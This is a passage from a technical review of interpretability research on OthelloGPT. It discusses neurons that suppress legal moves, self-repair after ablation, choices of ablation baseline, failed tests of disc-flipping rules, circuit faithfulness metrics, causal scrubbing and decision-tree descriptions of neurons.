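The pattern neurons that Lin and colleagues found in layer 7 match board patterns as closely as the others, with F1 scores above 0.99, but they have the opposite effect on the output. When Lin and colleagues ablated these neurons, the probability of the move that the patterns make legal rose by 15% on average. In layers 3 to 6, the same test had lowered it by 1.5%. The output weights agree with the ablation, since almost all of the layer 7 neurons have an attribution below −0.8 to the logit of their move. (The post gives no unit for this figure. If it is a cosine, the output weights point almost directly away from the move's unembedding vector.)

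A neuron can detect that a move is legal and make the model less likely to predict it. The neuron's F1 score doesn't show this effect, because it measures how well the neuron's firing matches the board and doesn't depend on the output weights. Legal-move accuracy doesn't show it either, because removing the neuron raises the probability of a legal move, so the model's top-ranked move stays legal.

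### Why the model would suppress a legal move

Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons even out the probabilities of legal moves, which training on random games favours. The hand-built design needed such a step for moves that two patterns make legal at once. Suppose a position has eight legal moves, and one has a logit 1 higher than the other seven, which are equal. That move gets 28.0% of the probability and the others get 10.3% each. The expected loss is 2.149, compared with log 8 ≈ 2.079 for an even spread. A neuron that lowers the favoured move's logit by 1 removes the excess loss.

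If the 15% is in percentage points, as the figures for the earlier layers suggested, removing a typical layer 7 pattern neuron raises a move's probability from 12.5% to 27.5% and its logit by about 1. A relative rise of 15% would raise the probability only to 14.4%. Lin and colleagues write that the ablation "greatly increases" the probability, which fits percentage points better.

The post doesn't test one prediction of the levelling hypothesis, that a suppressing neuron should be more active when three lines make its square legal than when only one does. To level the legal moves, layer 7 must lower a move's score more when earlier layers have scored it too high. Lowering every legal move's score by the same amount would leave the scores as uneven as before and only narrow their lead over illegal moves.

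Like the other pattern neurons, these might respond to the logit that earlier layers have given a move rather than to the board itself. Such a neuron would be well suited to evening out the logits, because the right amount to subtract from each one depends on its current value. Singh and colleagues left out layer 7 when they replaced neurons with simple rules, because the layer seems to clean up the final output and simple rules don't explain it well.

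### Direct effects and total effects

Layer 7 comes after the other pattern neurons, so ablating one of them may change how strongly layer 7 suppresses a move. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) uses two definitions from causal inference to separate this kind of change from the ablation's direct effect on the move's logit. Let L(a, M) be the logit when the neuron has activation a and the later components have activations M. Ablation changes a to a′, which in turn changes M to M′.

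Total effect = L(a′, M′) − L(a, M)

Direct effect = L(a′, M) − L(a, M)

Ablation measures the total effect of removing a neuron. The neuron's direct attribution, with its sign reversed, estimates the direct effect of setting the neuron to zero. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect.

Suppose a layer 5 neuron adds 2.0 to the logit of C0, so the direct effect of removing it is −2.0. If layer 7 then suppresses C0 by 1.2 less, the logit falls by only 0.8, and the self-repair is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2. In a position with eight equally likely legal moves, the probability of C0 would drop from 12.5% to 6.0%, compared with 1.9% from the direct effect alone.

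How much the neuron contributes depends on what layer 7 was doing before the ablation. If layer 7 was already subtracting 1.2 in response to the neuron, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, only 0.8 of the 2.0 that the neuron added to the logit reached the output, and the ablation measured its net contribution correctly. If layer 7 instead contributed nothing until the neuron was removed and then added 1.2 as a backup, the full 2.0 had been reaching the output, and the ablation understates the neuron's normal role. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by comparing layer 7's contribution to the logit before and after the ablation.

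The compensation Nanda saw in OthelloGPT's last MLP is consistent with erasure, because the MLP was already lowering the logit before he patched anything. He did not measure how common this is.

Later layers can also amplify a change. When Nanda switched on L5N1393 in a game where C0 was illegal, the layer 7 neurons that had been lowering C0's logit became less active, which added to L5N1393's effect. Those layer 7 neurons can't have been evening out the logits of legal moves, because C0 was illegal. So layer 7 may suppress moves for more than one reason, and researchers correcting for self-repair can't assume that it always counteracts a change.

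### The same effect in language models

McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's original top answer.

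In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", ablating one layer caused a later attention layer to increase its contribution, which is the effect the paper is named after. Late MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of the response came from the MLPs. This looks much like OthelloGPT's last layer. However, text rarely has several equally likely next words, so the suppression in the language model probably has a cause other than levelling.

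Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. For many late heads, later components made up for part of the lost effect on average. The amount varied too much from token to token for a fixed correction to work, and sometimes it exceeded the lost effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons. After they removed one head from a model with 160 million parameters, the last-layer neuron that repaired the most on a given token was usually one that had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. Different neurons did this on different tokens, and no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of them. OthelloGPT should be easier to study because each layer 7 pattern neuron belongs to one square. Removing any earlier neuron for a square should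 therefore make the same few layer 7 neurons lower that square's logit less.

Part of the repair involves no neuron or head. Removing a component usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the scale by which the final normalisation divides it falls from S to S′, and every remaining contribution grows. If no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect,

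where logits are measured from their average. With an original logit of 12, a direct effect of −2.0 and S/S′ = 1.05, the change is 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5, so normalisation alone offsets a quarter of the loss. In the language models, they estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, and they warn that the figure is rough. Normalisation can also alter the result of an ablation in layer 7, where no other component comes later.

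### Dormant backups or suppression that was already there

Self-repair can hide almost all of a component's importance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examine a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads help produce that name. The correct name's logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's, and removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

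To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three known heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that the compensating components are dormant. In each of four language models that judge whether statements are true, they changed the activations of one or two important neurons in steps, from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one. A dormant backup would contribute nothing at first and then switch on partway. Instead, 68 of 81 later neurons and other units responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of these, 52 opposed the effect of the important neurons,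 and removing the neurons' signal weakened this opposition. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach behaved the same way.

This evidence comes mainly from one task and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or oppose words for truth and falsity. The share of opposing units might therefore be much lower elsewhere. Their account still fits the layer 7 pattern neurons, which suppress legal moves in the intact network.

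Gong and colleagues' procedure could test the connection directly. If a layer 7 neuron suppresses C0 because an earlier neuron has raised C0's logit, removing the layer 7 neuron should raise C0's probability less when the earlier neuron has already been removed. If the effect is the same size with or without the earlier neuron, the layer 7 neuron isn't compensating for it.

### Whether dropout is responsible

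Nanda attributes the redundancy in OthelloGPT to dropout. Li and colleagues built the network on minGPT, a codebase modelled on GPT-2 that includes dropout. GPT-2 small also had dropout, and its backups are well documented. But McGrath and colleagues found a form of self-repair, the Hydra effect, in a model trained without dropout. Dropout may still increase self-repair, but it isn't required.

Dropout may even discourage one form of compensation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. The cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2 on average. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models,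 possibly because of dropout, but two exceptions are too few to establish this, since the families differ in other ways too.

The levelling hypothesis would explain the compensation in OthelloGPT without relying on dropout. A layer that lowers the highest move scores will lower a move's score less when an ablation has already reduced it. Training a second OthelloGPT without dropout would help decide between the two explanations. If its last layer still lowered a move's score less after an ablation, dropout would not be needed to explain the effect.

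### What to put in the neuron's place

Even without self-repair, an ablation's result depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing gives those components false information, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination of activations that never occurs. To find out what a neuron contributes, an experimenter needs to measure only the effect of deletion.

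Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant that keeps the ablated model's output as close as possible to the original over many inputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The last column of the table gives the harm under optimal ablation as a share of the harm under each other method, for the median component.

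| Method | Replacement value | How it can mislead | Optimal ablation's harm as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The component may never be near 0 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Its average over the task | The average may lie between its usual values | 33.0% |
| Resample | Its value on a random other input | It brings in facts about the wrong input | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a closely matched input | It keeps whatever the two inputs share | 88.9% |
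| Optimal | The least harmful constant | It may suit the later layers' repairs | 100% |

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all remove all the information a component carries about the particular input. Any harm beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the harm from zero ablation in the median case. Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of self-repair, though, because it picks the replacement value that harms performance least after any compensation by later layers.

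The choice of replacement value hardly matters for a neuron whose activation is near zero unless its pattern is present. If the activation is 3 with the pattern and 0 without it, setting it to zero gives it the same value as on a matched board without the pattern.

Zero ablation can be badly misleading for a neuron that is always active. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 when C0 is legal and 4 when it isn't, and each unit of activation lowers C0's logit by 0.5. Replacing 5 with 4 removes only the neuron's response to the pattern, and raises the logit by 0.5. Replacing 5 with 0 raises it by 2.5. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal activation and −1 is its activation on the matched input. On this scale, zero ablation sets a neuron that is silent on the matched input to −1, and the always-active neuron to −9.

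Lin and colleagues don't report which replacement value they used. If layer 7's pattern neurons are nearly inactive when their patterns are absent, the 15% is a fair measure of their effect. But if they are always somewhat active and cross the firing threshold only when the pattern is present, zero ablation would exaggerate the effect. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the negative output weights are independent evidence for it.

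Zero ablation can even reverse the apparent direction of a component's effect. Rushing and Nanda set a last-layer head in the 160-million-parameter model to zero on tokens where it was raising the correct answer's logit. In some cases the logit rose further, which only the change in normalisation could have caused. They advise either holding the normalisation scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

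### Predicting legal moves without the direct path

An experiment by Maar shows that OthelloGPT hardly needs the direct route from layers 5 and 6 to the logits to rank a legal move first. He replaced the input to layer 7's MLP with the sum of the residual stream after layer 0 and the output of layer 7's attention heads. This removed everything that layers 1 to 6 had written at the current move, except what those attention heads had read and passed on.

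On 1,024 test games, the modified network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% for the unmodified network. If Maar scored every move, these rates correspond to about 37 and 4 errors. The F1 score for the whole set of legal moves fell further, from 0.993 to 0.961, so the missing route does improve the network's output. Maar doesn't report how evenly the modified network spread its probability over the legal moves, which would be the most interesting measure under the levelling hypothesis.

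The predictions stayed almost intact even though the network never produces this combination of inputs by itself. Such inputs usually count against an ablation, but they strengthen this result because spoofing would be expected to damage the predictions. Maar also removed other layers at selected stages of the game and found nothing comparable.

The neurons in layers 5 and 6 could still be essential. Layer 7's attention heads read what those neurons wrote to the residual stream, at the current move and earlier ones, and can copy that information forward. A neuron like L5N1393 may therefore affect the C0 logit both directly and through layer 7's attention. If either route is enough, a large direct attribution is not evidence that the direct route is necessary, and blocking only that route would make the neuron look less important than it is.

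An experimenter could separate the routes by testing three ablations on positions where only the diagonal makes C0 legal. The first removes the neuron's output from the input to layer 7's attention but leaves it in the residual stream, the second does the reverse, and the third removes it from both. If C0's probability falls sharply only in the third case, each route can compensate for the loss of the other.

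## Disc-flipping neurons that failed a test of sufficiency

Maar's finding about layer 7 was a by-product of his bachelor's thesis, in which he tried to explain how OthelloGPT's MLPs flip captured discs. He found a neuron that seemed to flip discs along one diagonal, generalised it to a rule for every line on the board, and tested all the rules together. Except in the later layers, a network using the neurons he had matched to the rules did no better than one with every MLP neuron held at its average.

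### One neuron and one diagonal

According to Maar, the attention heads do much of the board updating. They copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving extra weight to moves that flipped the disc there. He tested this by reducing the heads' input to little more than the directions for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped". Over 64,000 games, the probe gave the same reading as with the full input on 82% of occupied squares. If he is right, the MLPs only have to add the new disc and flip the discs it captures.

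In one game, Maar followed the square D3 through layer 1. The attention heads marked D3 as "mine", and the MLP then correctly marked it as flipped by the latest move and now "theirs". He used direct attribution to trace this change to a single neuron, L1N1411. Comparing its input weights with the probe directions suggested that it fires when a player has just placed a disc on F5, G6 or H7 and captured every disc on the diagonal between that square and C2.

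Maar examined two flips in this way, and each seemed to come from one neuron with the expected weights. L1N1411 also passed the ablation test that he later applied to the whole network. But even if single neurons caused only half of all flips, two randomly chosen flips would both come from single neurons a quarter of the time.

### A rule for every line

Each of Maar's rules has three parts: an end square that is already "theirs", a direction, and a number n of "mine" discs, from one to six, that must flip before the line reaches the end square. For example, if a player places a disc on F5 and flips E4 and D3, the rule is (C2, up-left, 2). L1N1411 would cover this rule and the ones with n = 3 and n = 4. Each rule describes a new disc, n flipped discs and an end disc in a straight line. The rules therefore correspond one to one with the board patterns, and at most 960 can apply.

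To assign neurons to rules, Maar compared each neuron's average activation when a rule held with its average when the rule did not, over 10,000 games. He counted the neuron as following the rule if the difference exceeded 0.17. He chose this threshold because the GELU function never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron whose average rises by more than 0.17 must have a positive average when the rule holds.

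A difference of this size doesn't imply that the neuron is also negative when the rule doesn't hold, although Maar took it to suggest this. A neuron that averages 1.2 when the rule holds and 1.0 when it doesn't would pass. So would a neuron with an activation of 2 in a tenth of the positions where the rule holds and 0 everywhere else. The layer 0 neurons that mark the latest move could also pass. If the one for F5 has an activation of 2 after that move and 0 otherwise, it passes for every rule in which the new disc is on F5, although it detects nothing about any other disc.

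Most rules had either no neurons or a handful, and some had a great many, especially in later layers.

### Keeping only the assigned neurons

For each move, Maar's program worked out which rules applied and set every neuron not assigned to one of them to its mean activation. He then compared this ablated network with the intact one, using a probe for "flipped" found by Andrew Lee. He scored only the squares where the probe's reading of the intact network changed from one layer to the next, in either direction, and counted how often the probe gave the same new reading for the ablated network.

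For the baseline, Maar set all the neurons to their means. The baseline score may not be zero, because the attention heads can change some readings by themselves. If the assigned neurons did the flipping, keeping them should have raised the score well above the baseline.

In a variant of the test, Maar fixed each assigned neuron at its average activation over positions where its rule held. This is the stricter kind of sufficiency test described at the beginning, because the neuron's activation then indicates only that the rule holds.

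The assigned neurons beat the baseline only in later layers, where so many met the criterion that much of the network stayed intact. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen neurons might have worked as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) controls for this by comparing each proposed set of connections in a language model with 100 random sets of the same size. Maar reports no such comparison, so his later-layer result is weak evidence for the rules.

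### Why the test may have failed

A loose selection criterion alone is unlikely to explain the failure, though Maar says his could have been stricter. Wrongly included neurons keep their normal activations, which leaves more of the network intact and should usually make the test easier to pass. Missing neurons do more harm, because when a move triggers only rules with no assigned neurons, the test is identical to the baseline. A criterion based on activation also ignores output weights, so the neurons it selects may respond to a capture without outputting any information about flipped discs.

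The criterion may also have found only some of the neurons that share the work. Suppose the probe's reading changes once the total push towards "flipped" exceeds 1, and ten neurons contribute 0.15 each. If the criterion finds five of them, they push by only 0.75 and the reading stays the same. The score is then no better than the baseline, although these neurons supply half of the push. L1N421 is a real example of shared work, since two similar neurons push C4 in the same direction.

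A continuous measure, such as how far the probe's reading moved, would have shown such partial contributions. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a continuous measure for a similar reason: accuracy can't show further damage once it is at its floor.

The rules also describe only discs that flip, while Maar's test included squares that the network first represented as flipped and then corrected. These corrections may be common, since *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports fluctuating estimates. The neurons that make the corrections would have been among those Maar set to their mean activations.

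Ablating so many neurons might have damaged the network in other ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that interventions often create internal states that the network never produces naturally, and that this is only sometimes harmful. How much this matters here depends on whether Maar ablated one layer at a time or all of them together, which he doesn't specify in his post. Neurons in the same layer don't feed into one another, so in a one-layer test the assigned neurons would receive their usual input and fire as usual. If he ablated every layer, the assigned neurons in layer 3 would have received a board representation that layers 0 to 2 had failed to update.

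Maar says his code may also have a bug, as he had tested it thoroughly only on the L1N1411 example. The most likely explanation is still that his rules missed much of what flips the discs, because L1N421 gives independent evidence that the work of flipping is shared. He says he should have picked random rules and checked their neurons before running such a large experiment. If he continued, he would start with a single square or rule and study the cases where the ablated network fails to flip a disc.

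### What the result means for legal-move neurons

Maar scored the probe's reading of flipped discs rather than move probabilities, so his result concerns how the network updates the board. The pattern neurons in layers 5 and 6 instead take the board state as input and promote a legal square, so the evidence for them would stand even if every assigned flipping neuron failed his test.

Even for board updating, the test covers only exact capture rules. L1N421 ignores disc colours, so it sometimes fires after A4 when nothing in the column flips. No rule for that column applies at those moves, so Maar's procedure would probably set the neuron to its mean just when it was changing the network's reading of the board. A network that updated the board entirely by approximate rules like L1N421's could fail his test.

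### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Keeping a proposed set of components and ablating the rest is a common way to test a circuit, which is a part of a network that supposedly carries out one task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, defined three criteria for such tests while studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Let F be the average gap between the logits of the correct and the incorrect name, M the whole model and C the circuit with everything else ablated. A circuit is

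- faithful if F(C) is close to F(M);
- complete if F(C without K) stays close to F(M without K) for every subset K of the circuit;
- minimal if, for every component v, there is some subset K whose removal makes v matter.

A completeness test detects backups that the circuit leaves out. Suppose two groups of neurons can each flip D3, and a researcher has found only one of them. The circuit is faithful because that group alone is enough to flip D3. Removing the group from the circuit leaves nothing that flips D3, but if it is removed from the whole network, the second group can still do so.

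Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads retained 87% of the full model's gap of 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was even more faithful to the full model but more clearly incomplete. Random choices of K revealed no serious problem with the larger circuit. But when the researchers searched for the worst K, the circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the entire original gap.

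Maar's neurons failed on faithfulness, the least demanding of these criteria in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a version that subtracts the baseline:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the performance measure and ∅ is the model with every candidate component ablated. In Maar's test, m(M) is 100% by definition. If the baseline were 60%, a circuit scoring 80% would have a faithfulness of 0.5, and one scoring 60% would have a faithfulness of 0. His early-layer circuits would score about 0 whatever the baseline was.

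Neurons can pass this kind of test. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the effect. The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, while Maar selected his by when they were active. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a model designed to have interpretable neurons. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to retain 95% of the original probability.

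Maar could also have run the reverse test, removing only the assigned neurons from the intact network. If D3 then failed to flip, the neurons would be necessary but would need other components to flip it. If D3 still flipped, either the neurons would be irrelevant or others would be compensating. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds removal tests to its evaluation of circuits because faithfulness doesn't measure how much the intact model depends on a circuit.

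Small changes in method can also alter a circuit's faithfulness score considerably, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies and found that each used a different kind of ablation. Repeating Maar's experiment with activations from other games instead of mean activations might therefore give a different result.

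A circuit can also score high on faithfulness without reproducing the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for the Mary-and-John task. With mean ablation, the circuits matched the model on at least 97.3% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on at most 41.7% of those it got wrong. Adding omitted heads to Wang and colleagues' circuit raised its match on the model's errors from 14% to 75%. Maar's test should reveal this kind of gap, because he compared the ablated network with the intact network's readings, including the wrong ones, rather than with the true board.

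### Swapping activations that a hypothesis treats as equal

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published by an AI safety organisation in 2022, proposes a stricter test. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable, and the method swaps them all at once to see whether performance survives. For L1N1411, a simplified version would work like this:

1. Choose a position where a disc on F5 has just captured E4 and D3.
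2. Give L1N1411 its activation from a random other position where the same rule holds.
3. Give every neuron that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant its activation from a random position.
4. Check whether the probe still reads D3 as flipped, and repeat for many positions.

The full method works backwards from the output and applies the same swaps to the inputs of every relevant component. Maar's variant with fixed activations resembles step 2 but uses an average instead of a sampled value. Redwood Research objects to averages partly because they remove the normal variation in a component's activity. The hypothesis is only that the information in a component is irrelevant, and substituting a random real activation tests that more directly.

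Redwood Research applied the method to induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence the way it went before. The standard explanation recovered only 35% of the model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. A revised explanation that let information flow along several more paths recovered 86%. Maar's rules might improve in the same way if he added the neurons that the failed cases revealed.

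Causal scrubbing has two requirements, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one of them was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) says the method is impractical for complicated hypotheses because the number of paths to test can grow exponentially.

A false explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features nearly always occur together, swapping activations can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A rough rule can also score too well if the hypothesis leaves out the components that suppress the neuron when the rule doesn't apply, as L0N377 does to L1N421 when B4 is empty. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses two explanations that both get perfect scores from causal scrubbing because they give the same outputs,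 although their internal steps differ. It proposes extra conditions that can distinguish them.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later commented that he no longer knew what its percentages meant. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and said the negative results helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter reported that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

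Shlegeris would now judge an explanation by whether it helps with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. Wang and colleagues had tried this with their circuit, which relies on detecting which name occurs twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name, the model favored the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. A control sentence that repeated the original name again did not have this effect. A flipping rule could be tested similarly by using it to predict positions where the network represents the board incorrectly. L1N421's rule already identifies some candidates, the positions after A4 where the neuron misfires.

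## Decision trees as descriptions of neurons, tested by controlled ablation

Maar wrote down his rules first and then looked for neurons that matched them. Singh and colleagues instead started with the neurons, using a learning algorithm to find the rule that best predicted each OthelloGPT MLP neuron's activation. They then tested the rules with two kinds of intervention. One includes the control that Lin and colleagues' ablations lacked, which covers cases where a different pattern makes the same square legal.

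### Growing a tree for each neuron

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. In Singh and colleagues' trees, the tests could use 320 features of a position, five for each of the 64 squares. Three record whether the square is mine, theirs or empty, a fourth whether the last move was there, and a fifth whether the last move flipped a disc there. A program can compute these features from the list of moves, so the trees don't depend on a probe. Trees that used probe readings instead did about as well.

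To build a tree for one neuron, the algorithm takes all the training positions and tries each feature as the first test. It keeps the one that minimises

the sum over "yes" positions of (a − ā(yes))² + the sum over "no" positions of (a − ā(no))²,

where a is the neuron's activation and ā is the average activation in each group. It then splits each of the two groups in the same way. Singh and colleagues allowed at most four tests in a row, split only groups of at least 100 positions, and required at least 50 positions in every final group, or leaf. The tree predicts the average activation of the leaf that a position falls into. With four levels of tests there are at most 16 leaves, so a tree can predict at most 16 different activations.

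The training set was 6,000 games, or about 360,000 positions. When the researchers tried between 60 and 30,000 games, the number of neurons with an F1 score above 0.7 hardly rose beyond 6,000. They ran that comparison with trees of depth eight, so it doesn't show whether a depth of four is enough.

Four tests are enough to identify a pattern of three or four squares, and a five-square pattern needs a fifth. For a neuron that fires when the diagonal from C0 towards H5 makes C0 legal, a tree could test whether C0 is empty, then whether D1 is theirs, then whether E2 is theirs. If E2 isn't theirs, the fourth test is whether E2 is mine, which identifies the three-square pattern. If E2 is theirs, the fourth test is whether F3 is mine, which identifies the four-square pattern.

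Of the 1,036 patterns, 440 span five or more squares. Singh and colleagues say their trees may miss such long conjunctions. The loss in fit is usually small because long patterns are rare, but some are too rare for a tree of any depth to capture. For example, a pattern that occurs five times in 60,000 boards would occur in about 30 positions in the training games, but each leaf must contain at least 50.

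### From a tree to a rule, and from a rule to neurons

To turn a tree into a rule, Singh and colleagues first separate the leaves with high activations from those with low ones using Otsu's threshold, the cut that minimizes the variance within the two groups. The tests on the path to each high-activation leaf form an AND, and the neuron's rule is the OR of these ANDs. They then simplify the wording, for instance by replacing "E2 is not theirs and not empty" with "E2 is mine".

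Their software also works in the other direction. A user enters a condition such as "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", and the program returns the neurons whose rules are true under that condition. Four invented neurons show what this search finds:

| The neuron's rule | Returned for the query? |
|---|---|
| C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine | Yes |
| (C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine) OR (C0 empty AND C1 theirs AND C2 mine) | Yes, although it also covers a pattern along row C |
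| C0 empty AND D1 theirs | Yes, although it also fires when no disc closes the line |
| C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine AND B0 mine | Presumably not, because the query doesn't mention B0 |

The search therefore returns every neuron that should fire when the pattern is present. Some of these neurons may also fire in many other positions, which affects the result of removing the whole set.

### Why trees fit better than a weighted sum

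Singh and colleagues compared the trees with two simpler methods. Lasso regression predicts the activation as a weighted sum of the 320 features, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. RIPPER, an older rule-learning algorithm, produces an ordered list of ANDs that predict whether a neuron is on or off. To compare the trees with RIPPER, they also trained trees to predict on or off, counting a neuron as on when its activation exceeded a tenth of its maximum. The trees predicted activations better than lasso did and had higher F1 scores than RIPPER.

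Lasso could not fit an AND well because it adds a fixed amount to its prediction for each condition that holds. Suppose a neuron fires only when three conditions all hold, and each is true half the time, independently of the others. A three-level tree predicts the neuron perfectly. The best weighted sum explains only 3/7 of the variance, or about 43%, because it predicts partial activation when only two of the conditions hold.

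Like lasso, a real neuron starts from a weighted sum, but it then passes that sum through a GELU. A model of the same form would have been a stronger baseline than lasso. It would fit a neuron that sums weak evidence from thirty squares well, while a tree with at most 15 tests could capture only part of that neuron's behavior.

Two further measures compare the trees with the neurons' input weights. Singh and colleagues used the probes to read each neuron's input weights and took the features that stood out. Containment is the share of these features that a method also found. The Jaccard index is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If the features from the weights are C0 empty, D1 theirs and E2 mine, and a tree uses the first two plus B2 empty, containment is 2/3 and the Jaccard index is 2/4.

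The trees did best on both measures. This is useful evidence because a tree could predict a neuron's activation from squares that merely correlate with the ones the neuron depends on. The comparison relies on reading weights through a probe, which is uncertain, though Singh and colleagues' test for a second copy of the board partly justifies it.

### What a cutoff of 0.7 leaves unexplained

Singh and colleagues measure fit with R², the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that its tree accounts for:

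R² = 1 − (sum of (a − â)²) / (sum of (a − ā)²),

where â is the tree's prediction and ā is the neuron's average activation. They count a neuron as rule-based if its R² exceeds 0.7. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons pass, or 45%. That is more neurons in one layer than Lin and colleagues found in the whole network, but by a much looser standard.

A tree can pass this cutoff and still miss a whole pattern. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 when either of two patterns is present and 0 otherwise, and the patterns occur in 1.5% and 0.5% of positions. A tree that identifies the more common pattern perfectly and ignores the other has an R² of about 0.75. The neuron counts as rule-based, although the tree's rule misses a quarter of its firings.

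The cutoff can just as easily exclude a neuron that detects its pattern perfectly. Suppose another neuron fires at exactly the 2% of positions where its pattern is present, but at a strength of 1 half the time and 5 the other half, depending on something the tree can't capture. A tree that identifies the pattern perfectly has an R² of only 0.69, which is below the cutoff. So some of the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 may detect long patterns or vary in strength for reasons unrelated to the rule, instead of doing something more diffuse, as Singh and colleagues interpret them to be doing.

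A neuron can pass the cutoff without being a legal-move neuron. For example, L0N260 fires only after a player takes A4, so a tree with the single test "the last move was A4" should describe it almost perfectly. The best evidence that the rules in layers 5 and 6 concern legal moves is the content of the rules and the effect of removing the neurons. Cao and colleagues rely on the interventions as well as the fit when they summarise this work as finding neurons in those two layers that implement the outflanking condition.

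### Replacing neurons with their trees

In the first intervention, Singh and colleagues replaced each rule-based neuron's activation with its tree's prediction. They did this in the first N layers and then in the last N, for different values of N, leaving out layer 7. Legal-move accuracy stayed high. A position counts as correct if the network's top K moves are all legal, where K is the number of legal moves. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered probabilities q have moved from the original probabilities p, stayed low. It is the sum over moves of p(m) log(p(m)/q(m)), and it can detect changes that don't affect accuracy.

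When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. The network evidently needs information that these neurons carry, and a tree's 16 values preserve enough of it. What the trees leave unexplained seems to matter little for the choice of move. The rules therefore pass the sufficiency test in which a rule supplies the neuron's activation.

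Maar had tried something similar when he fixed each neuron at its average activation under its rule, but he also silenced the neurons that his rules didn't mention. Singh and colleagues left those running. In layer 5, more than half of the neurons kept their real activations during the test, so it doesn't show that the rules could do the layer's work alone. (Singh and colleagues cite Maar's flipping circuits as a mechanism that is not rule-based, although his proposal consisted of explicit rules.)

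The test was also somewhat easier than it may appear, because the trees take the true board as input. If replacing neurons in layer 1 damages the network's own representation of the board, a real neuron in layer 5 would receive the damaged version, while a tree there would still receive the true board. Errors in earlier layers therefore don't affect the trees' outputs. The test would be harder if the trees took their inputs from probes during the altered run.

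### Removing the neurons for one pattern

The second intervention concerns single squares and comes closest to testing the rule "this square is legal because of that diagonal". For C0, the procedure would look like this:

1. Choose two three-square patterns that make C0 legal, such as the diagonal through D1 to E2 and the row through C1 to C2. Pick one at random as the target and use the other as the control.
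2. Find all the neurons whose rules are true when the target pattern is present.
3. In 500 test games, collect the positions with the target pattern but not the control, and those with the control but not the target.
4. Set the neurons to zero in both sets of positions and measure the effect on C0.

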